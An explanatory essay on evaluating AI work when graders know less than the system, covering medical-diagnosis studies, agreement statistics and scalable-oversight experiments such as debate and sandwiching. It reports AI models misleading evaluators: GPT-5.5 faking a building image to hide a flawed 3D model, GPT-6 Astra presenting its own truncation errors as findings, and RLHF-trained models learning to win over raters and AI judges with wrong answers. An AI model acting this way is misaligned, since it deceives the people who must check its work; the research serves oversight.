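The main drawback of a work sample is the human time it takes. A computer can mark 198 multiple-choice answers instantly, but six models doing 11 tasks each produce 66 pieces of work for a person to grade. If each takes two hours, that is more than three weeks of one person's working time, and Epoch had newer models to test within a month.

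AI grading would save most of that time, but so far it has been too lenient. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and human evaluators compare each AI submission with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system's success rate rose from 2.5% at the index's launch to about 16% with Claude Fable 5. When the evaluators tried AI judges, the judges ranked the models in the right order but put GPT-5.5's success rate at almost three times the rate the human evaluators found, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have known that the model itself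 was flawed.

Even these projects are more clearly defined than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They concluded that high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and come with nearly everything needed to do them. By contrast, the models doing Epoch's own work had to gather some of the context themselves.

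Every suggests that people build a small test from their own work and grade it by their own standard. This is good advice for anyone who can recognise good work. It wouldn't help the town councillors with the suspension bridge, who can tell whether a report is clear but not whether it is right about the cables. They would need someone else to grade the test, perhaps an engineer from another town who has to sign off on bridges and live with the consequences.

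### When a capable model looks weak

A good model can also score badly because of how it is run. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* says that the companies that run models for customers sometimes cut answers short, allow less text than they advertise or pass on the wrong settings. It reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some of these companies and below 40% through others. Someone who had tested it only through one of the worst would have placed it near the non-experts with web access. These problems tend to be worst for new models, so results are least reliable in the days after a release, when most people want them.

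The software around a model, often called a harness, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, and the more powerful harness cost $4,100 to run instead of $24,200. Which score matters depends on the reader's purpose. The higher score is more relevant to a customer who will use the powerful harness, and the lower one to a researcher who wants to know what the model can do with little help. A harness built for these particular games might even supply some of the ability itself.

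A failure is strong evidence of weakness only if a capable model would rarely have failed under the same conditions. If 95% of weak models fail a test and 5% of capable ones do, a weak model is 19 times as likely to fail as a capable one. If a clumsy setup raises the failure rate of capable models to 60%, that ratio drops to about 1.6. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an earlier trial on three tasks, the researcher spent only 30 to 60 minutes getting AI systems to do each task and admitted that more effort could have improved the results. The systems failed all three, which is better evidence of what a busy person could get out of them in that time than of what they were capable of.

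GPT-6 Astra made the same mistake in one of Epoch's October tasks, which was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models couldn't do.

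## Medical diagnosis: comparing AI with doctors who disagree

Doctors who grade a diagnosis are often less sure of their judgment than Epoch's staff, who could decide for themselves whether a piece of work was good enough to use. Two experienced doctors can read the same notes and name different diseases, and sometimes nobody finds out who was right. To judge a claim that an AI system diagnoses better than doctors, an outsider needs to know which doctors took part and how the testers decided which diagnosis was correct.

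### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that MAI-DxO, an experimental Microsoft system, solved up to 85% of a set of very hard medical cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. They said it also reached the right diagnosis more cost-effectively.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests doctors and AI systems on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which regularly publishes accounts of puzzling patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. The doctor or AI system first sees two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil. Antimicrobial drugs haven't helped her. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order specific tests, or commit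 to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only if the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that isn't in the file, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, which revealed that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

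MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, attributed the illness to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, then used a targeted test to confirm that the patient had drunk it, at a total cost of $795.

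| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | About $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The announcement's claims about accuracy and cost are both true, but they describe different versions of the system. The version that scored 85.5% spent more than twice as much as the doctors, and the version that spent less than the doctors scored 79.9%. The costs are rough estimates that assume $300 per visit and use test prices from one American health system. The table also shows that o3 alone scored 59 points higher than the doctors, so OpenAI's model accounts for most of MAI-DxO's lead.

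### Which doctors, and what they could use

The 21 doctors worked in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They tried only the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had held back while building the system, and spent about 12 minutes on each. The best doctor solved 41%.

Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But a family doctor seeing one of these patients would normally look things up, ask a colleague, and refer the patient to a specialist. The journal also chooses cases for their difficulty and teaching value, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how often these doctors are right about their own patients.

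Access to reference books can greatly change how doctors compare with AI. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports a test with hard questions about medicines. Primary care doctors scored 48.3% without reference books and 61.3% with them, while Google DeepMind's system scored 73.3%. The system's lead was therefore 12 percentage points over doctors with books and 25 over doctors without them.

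Microsoft's researchers dealt with part of this problem in a new version of their study, which *Science* published in October 2026. Doctors who could consult reference materials solved 36.1% of the New England Journal cases, while MAI-DxO solved 83.2%, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). MAI-DxO's score was 2.3 times the doctors', down from "more than four times" in the earlier version but still a very large gap. On 325 records of emergency patients, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. But UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists and medical teams, who usually handle such cases, again took no part.

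The new version also confirmed that much of the ability comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the journal cases, as Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports. MAI-DxO added about four points and saved about $3,000 a case, but it made almost no difference on the emergency cases. A Microsoft spokesperson explained that gains in accuracy shrink as models approach a theoretical ceiling. Errors in the reference diagnoses may partly account for that ceiling. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%), according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*.

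The two versions together are strong evidence that a good language model can work through a difficult written case and name the recorded diagnosis far more often than a generalist working alone. They aren't evidence that it beats a hospital team, or that patients would be healthier if doctors used it. They also don't show how it would do with ordinary patients. None of the journal's patients turned out to be healthy or to have something harmless, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. If a system wrongly suspected a rare disease in 50 of every 1,000 healthy people who visited a clinic, it would send them for tests they didn't need, but its score on these cases would be unaffected.

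### Real patients and randomised trials

In April 2026 a team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a test in which OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians diagnosed 76 real emergency patients from the same text in their records. With only what was known at triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient, o1 was right 67% of the time and the doctors 50–55%, according to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*. With more detail, o1 reached 82% and the doctors 70–79%.

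This baseline is much fairer than Microsoft's first one, because these were real patients whom emergency doctors had to diagnose. But the sample is small. At the later stage, o1's lead over the better doctor is about two patients. The model also read only text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see how ill someone looks. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) quotes Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, as doubting that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. However, o1 dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger.

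Between April and November 2025, 98 people in Boston described their symptoms in writing to Google's system AMIE before an appointment with a doctor. The doctor's final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and among its first seven in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. Evaluators who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective, though the doctors could also examine the patients and read their full records.

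TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that a doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety, although the supervisors flagged one made-up statement and clarified something in five cases. Zero stops in 98 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many stops in a busy clinic.

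Unlike those two studies, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned whether general cardiologists had help from an AI, AMIE, when they assessed 107 patients with a suspected inherited heart disease. Subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the assessments the cardiologists wrote alone and in 13.1% of those they wrote with AMIE's help. This is good evidence that AMIE improved their written assessments, but the trial didn't follow the patients to see whether they did better.

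Other trials show that people may gain little from using a skilled model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those who could use a language model scored 76% on written cases and those who couldn't scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the public. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. A hospital that bought such a model because it scored well on its own might see very little benefit.

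### Agreement beyond chance

All these scores depend on somebody's verdict about what the right answer was, and doctors who give verdicts often disagree. Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same cases independently reach the same conclusion. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two people who mostly say "healthy" will mostly agree even if neither can recognise the disease. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, known as Cohen's kappa:

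κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each examine the same 100 scans and each call 10 of them abnormal, but only two scans are on both lists. They agree on those two and on the 82 that both call normal, or 84% of the scans. If each had picked 10 scans at random, they would have agreed on about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these doctors hardly agree about which scans are abnormal.

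Nori and colleagues used kappa to check the AI model that graded diagnoses from MAI-DxO and human doctors. When physicians regraded 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses, kappa was 0.70. They agreed with the AI grader on about 53 of the 56, or 95%, compared with the 82% expected by chance. For 56 of the human doctors' diagnoses, kappa was 0.87. In four of the five disagreements across both sets, the physicians thought the AI grader had been too strict, so there is no sign that it inflated MAI-DxO's score.

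But kappa measures only agreement, so two doctors who learned the same mistaken rule can have a kappa of 1 and both be wrong.

### Why matching a panel can't show that a system is better

When doctors disagree, testers often let a panel vote and treat the majority's answer as correct. Suppose a panel judges whether each of 100 patients has a disease, and is right about 85 of them. A system that copies the panel would score 100%, while a system that is always right would score 85%. Even a perfect score shows only that the system agrees with the panel, so no score can show that it is better than the panel. The doctors may also have no calculations to redo, unlike the physicists who found mistakes in their own answer key.

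*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes adjusting an AI judge until it agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, or until it stops improving. This is a reasonable way to make expert judgement cheaper, but if the judge became better than the experts, its agreement score would go down.

A panel can still show that a system beats doctors who know less than the panel does. The subspecialists in the cardiology trial could recognise the general cardiologists' mistakes. Experts may also change their minds after reading a system's reasons, as the physicists did. But to show that a system is better than the best available experts, testers usually need evidence other than those experts' opinions.

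One possible check is a biopsy, in which a pathologist looks at tissue under a microscope. It can show that a radiologist was wrong about a scan, but pathologists disagree too. Joann Elmore and colleagues reported in 2015 that pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched an expert consensus in 96% of invasive cancers, but in only 48% of cases of atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer). Doctors also take biopsies only when something already looks suspicious, so biopsies can't reveal the cancers that everybody missed.

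Follow-up can reveal cancers that radiologists miss. MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, randomly assigned mammograms to be read either by two radiologists or with AI support, which usually required only one radiologist. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Over the next two years, another 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings. Screening had caught 80% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the other. Because these figures include cancers found later, the radiologists' judgments did not limit how well screening with AI could score. However, the trial supports a claim about radiologists using AI, not AI alone, and the difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance.

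Some of the extra cancers that AI helped to find might never have harmed anyone. To find out whether earlier detection helps, researchers have to count deaths, a measure that outsiders can also understand. They can't just compare how long patients live after diagnosis. If a cancer will kill someone at 70 whatever doctors do, finding it at 64 instead of 67 doubles the survival time from three years to six, even though the patient lives no longer. Comparing deaths in two randomly chosen groups avoids this mistake, but it takes many years and a very large trial, and by then developers will have replaced the AI system.

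### Finding the better judge without an answer key

Sometimes nobody can wait for the outcome, or there will never be a clear one. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to look for expertise in such cases in 2003. They reasoned that an expert should give different answers to different cases and the same answer when the same case comes up again:

index = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Suppose three doctors rate how likely each of three moles is to be cancerous, from 0 to 100, and see each mole twice without realising it. A doctor's inconsistency is the variance between their two ratings of the same mole, averaged over the three moles. Their discrimination is the variance between their average ratings of the three moles, multiplied by two because they saw each mole twice.

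| Doctor | Mole 1 | Mole 2 | Mole 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 24 | 50, 54 | 80, 84 | 1,800 | 8 | 225 |
| B | 40, 60 | 45, 65 | 50, 70 | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |
| C | 80, 84 | 50, 54 | 20, 24 | 1,800 | 8 | 225 |

Someone with no medical knowledge can see that B's ratings are nearly useless, because they vary more for the same mole than between different moles. But A and C have the same high index even though they rank the moles in opposite orders, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. A doctor who rated moles by the patient's age would also get a high index. A low index is therefore strong evidence against expertise, but a high one is only weak evidence for it.

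The index is easy to calculate for AI judges, which can grade the same answer repeatedly without remembering it. But with its randomness turned off, a model may repeat itself exactly, which makes the inconsistency zero and the index infinite however bad the model is, so testers would have to vary something irrelevant, such as the wording. Work on AI judges tends to look at consistency and accuracy separately. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two small AI judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. The team's own procedure screens judges for an AI dental hygiene coach by looking for unusable scores, bias and disagreement. It leaves accuracy to a final comparison with experts, which the team hasn't yet done.

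In a 2017 paper, Dražen Prelec and colleagues described a way to get the right answer from a group in which most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people gave than the group predicted.

Suppose that 100 doctors see the same patient, who has either a common disease or a rare one that looks much like it. All of them know that about 90% of doctors would say "common" if the patient had the common disease, and that 65% would still say "common" if the patient had the rare one, because few doctors know the sign that distinguishes it. The patient has the rare disease, so 65 doctors say "common", 35 say "rare", and a simple vote gives the wrong diagnosis.

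None of the doctors is certain which disease the patient has, so each predicts a share of "common" answers between 65% and 90%. Suppose those who answer "common" predict 84% on average and those who answer "rare" predict 75%, which makes the overall average 81%. Only 65% answer "common", while 35% answer "rare", more than the predicted 19%, so the method picks "rare". If the patient had the common disease, 90% would answer "common", which is more than the doctors would predict, and the method would pick "common". In both cases, the true answer gets a larger share than predicted because doctors who are unsure hedge their predictions toward the other possibility.

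In tests on subjects that included state capitals, art prices and skin lesions, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It requires people to answer honestly and independently, and to estimate realistically how others would answer in each case. At least some of them must also have evidence that points to the truth. If 5% of doctors believe in a quack cure and everyone expects only 2% to, the method would favor the cure because it is surprisingly popular.

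Rui Ai and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025). Their methods use how different models' answers are related, and did better than majority voting in their tests. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also combines AI judges without reference answers, by estimating how reliable each judge is, but cautions that better agreement doesn't mean that shared biases are gone. If every model has learned the same mistake, none of these methods can find the right answer, because no model gives it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used eight AI judges to assess advertising in chatbots' answers and found that adding judges doesn't necessarily add independent measurements. A majority vote of all eight matched people's preferences less well than one small model trained on such preferences.

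## Experiments with judges who know less than the AI

To measure how often an outsider gets expert questions wrong, researchers need questions with known answers, which they keep from the judge. A diagnosis that doctors disagree about is unsuitable because there is no agreed answer to check the judge's against. With known answers, researchers can count how often the judge is right, with and without an AI system's help, and compare the judge's confidence with the results.

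### Sandwiching

The basic design goes back to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher. It is called "sandwiching" because it uses a model that is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another. The less skilled group does the task with the model's help but can't consult the experts, who afterwards supply the correct answers. For example, law students might use a model to review contracts, and experienced lawyers would mark the reviews. The students stand in for people who will one day have to judge the work of a system that no expert can check.

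Researchers often report how much of the gap between the two groups the help has closed:

(accuracy with help − accuracy without help) ÷ (expert accuracy − accuracy without help)

If the students are right about 60% of the contracts on their own and 75% with the model's help, and the lawyers are right about 90%, that help has closed half the gap between the students and the lawyers.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people work on difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. The participants did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the model did alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. In the medical experiment with members of the public, however, access to a skilled model brought no improvement.

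### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In a chat, the judge has to notice the model's mistakes. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving that job to a second AI system. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. The proposal relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tried this with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. One argued for the correct answer to a question about the story, and the other argued for a wrong one. Both could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of the debates,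 compared with 74% of cases when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate had no advantage.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got AI debates to work on the same kind of question:

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
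|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 93% | 89% or more |

Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap for the model judges and nearly all of it for the human ones.

One of their debates was about a character called Teena. In both answers, she went on a hike with her neighbour Eddie. The correct answer was that they looked for uranium, found none and ate lunch, and the wrong one was that Eddie taught her about isotopes on the way. The debater defending the correct answer quoted a line saying that they had "hiked and searched most of the forenoon". The opponent quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive, which looks like good evidence for the wrong answer. In the next round, the first debater replied that this conversation takes place later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother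 asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The opponent insisted that Teena was learning throughout the story, but quoted no line showing that the lesson happened on the hike. The judge gave the correct answer an 85% chance.

The judge could do this without reading the story or knowing any physics, because the mother's question was genuine and easy to understand. A single adviser arguing for the wrong answer could also have quoted Eddie's explanation, and the judge would have had to think to ask where it took place.

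Few real disputes come with software that guarantees the evidence. Khan and colleagues concede that without it, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true. The councillors with the suspension bridge could treat the sensor readings as guaranteed evidence if both engineers accepted them, but they would still have to judge whether each engineer had drawn the right conclusion from those readings.

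### When the judge lacks skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, including problems in mathematics, science and logic. The judges, mostly weaker language models, still did better with debate than with a single adviser who was wrong half the time, but such an adviser is easy to beat. Debate brought little or no gain over judges answering the questions by themselves.

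The researchers also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real AI system would. The judge was then equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so the judge's agreement was no evidence that the answer was right (a likelihood ratio of 1). In a debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers that the AI had chosen.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain why results differ so much. The experiment used programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. One AI proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong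 ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. For example, if a critic says a program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through that input without being able to write a better program. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But it makes sense that a critic would help little if it is no better than the judge at spotting errors. Anyone who plans to rely on an AI critic could first test it on problems with known answers.

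Experiments with human judges have mostly tested a gap in knowledge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about.

| Subject | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
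|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
| Little-known developments | 41.3%, then 57.6% | 51.3%, then 48.8% |

Debate helped the judges in both experiments, but having a single adviser didn't help in either. But Carro and colleagues' judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% isn't much better than guessing. On related claims that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper states that the benefit carried over to these claims, but the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so it is no evidence of a benefit. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%.

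So debate can help judges who lack skill, not only those who lack access to a text, but the best evidence for this comes from AI judges with a capable critic. Very weak judges may need a less adversarial method. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger ones did about 3% worse.

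### Wrong answers that look right

The debaters in most of these experiments argued for wrong answers because researchers had told them to. A model could also learn to argue for wrong answers without anyone intending it. Companies commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the model learns to give answers that get high ratings. If the raters can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training rewards both.

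In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a story they had in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program they could run. RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading task and by 18.3 percentage points on the programming task. On the reading task, the share of all verdicts that were mistaken rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

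The trained models supported wrong answers about the stories with invented or one-sided evidence. Their wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

In December 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer, and that the program scoring the answers never saw the stories. Under those conditions a model can learn to sound right without learning to be right. When they gave the full stories to both the model and the scoring program, and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to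 72% and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human evaluators. People in the original study did accept the models' wrong answers, so it still shows how easily a plausible argument can mislead a judge working under a time limit. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such arguments.

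A later, sounder experiment produced the same kind of failure with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker judge model accepted its solution. The model's accuracy rose at first. Then it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

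The critic also had to be restricted. Without a word limit, its objections grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers solved this by limiting the critic to 150 words, but they point out that a short objection may leave out something the judge needs.

### Is the more persuasive side usually right?

AI systems can now persuade people better than the best human debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the public discuss British policy questions with AI systems and with 56 human debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times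 as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

This advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems gave. Their replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

An AI that gives more information isn't necessarily more accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a check of 466,769 factual claims that AI systems made while trying to persuade people. According to The Decoder, the claims' average accuracy was 77 out of 100, and the most persuasive systems were the least accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that telling the systems to supply plenty of facts and evidence made them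 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade, but reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from about 80% to 60%.

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these experiments can't show whether people ended up believing something true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about physics, probability and logic that have correct answers. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 argued against whatever answer the person had given to the last question. It persuaded people 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. That difference could easily be due to chance, so being persuaded by GPT-4.5 was no evidence that it was right.

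Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as opposing debaters did, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Greater persuasiveness therefore helped the judges only when an equally persuasive opponent argued the other side, though both sides in that experiment had genuine quotations to draw on.

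Style can sway the verdict even when the AI has an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a common bias, for example by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. They had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so such rewrites probably have a smaller effect on average.

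### Finding the faulty step

In theory, the judge of a debate can check a single step instead of weighing long speeches. A false conclusion must rest on a false step somewhere, and the opponent only has to lead the judge to it.

Suppose an AI system claims to have added up a million numbers, and a second system says that the total is wrong. The judge can't add a million numbers, but can ask the first system for the subtotals of ten blocks of 100,000. If these add up to the claimed total and the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. The second system names a wrong subtotal, the first splits that block into ten smaller ones and gives their subtotals, and they repeat the process. After six rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. A list a thousand times as long would take only three more rounds.

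This works because the second system can add up any block itself, so it always knows which one to dispute. In many arguments, though, the opponent can't tell which step is wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them contains a subtle mistake, and the opponent has time to examine only 30. It will find the mistake 3% of the time. Otherwise it can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent could also say about a sound argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, prover–estimator debate, in which the opponent roughly has to say how likely each step is to be true instead of naming the false one.

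Finding the step may not be enough either. Both sides in the dispute over the abc conjecture agree that it comes down to Corollary 3.12, but an outsider can't check that corollary. The method needs a last step that the judge can check, such as a number in a list, a line in a story or the output of a program.

It is also unclear whether debate will keep up as AI improves. Elasky and colleagues cite research in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. They also cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised AI became stronger.

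### Helping judges to know when they are right

A judge who is right 75% of the time is much more useful if they also know which of their verdicts to doubt. Several aids might help judges with this, and the evidence is clearest for giving them feedback on questions with known answers.

Jones and colleagues gave some people an assistant that was always right and others one that was always wrong. Among those who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded people 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of telling the two apart. Even with feedback, 61% of people in the first experiment accepted the unreliable assistant's answer to the fifth question after seeing it get the first four wrong. They were unsure of their own answer to that question, which probably made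 them easier to persuade.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that practice with feedback builds expert intuition only in fields regular enough to learn from. A councillor who has learned to catch an AI system's mistakes about concrete bridges may still miss its mistakes about steel cables.

Michael and colleagues combined feedback with a score that punished overconfidence. If a judge ended the debate after t extra rounds and gave the correct answer a probability of p, the score was

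log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Ignoring the small penalty for extra rounds, a judge who assigned 90% probability to the correct answer scored −0.15, and one who assigned it 50% scored −1. A judge who was 99% sure of the wrong answer scored −6.6, which would take many good verdicts to offset. The judges were fairly well calibrated overall, but overconfident when they felt most certain.

Planted errors let judges measure how easily they are fooled. For example, someone could mix 20 answers known to be wrong into a model's output and have a colleague judge all the answers. If the colleague accepts eight of the 20, their estimated rate of false acceptances is 40%. There is little direct evidence that planting errors also improves people's judgement. The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues' first experiment, in which some people had an assistant that deliberately gave two wrong answers out of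 four. Of those who then heard it argue for a false answer, 71% accepted it, compared with 96% of those whose assistant had been right every time. These groups had only 21 and 24 people, respectively.

Planted errors can also be a poor substitute for real ones. Wen and colleagues tried to detect their models' wrong answers by examining the models' internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on the unintended errors.

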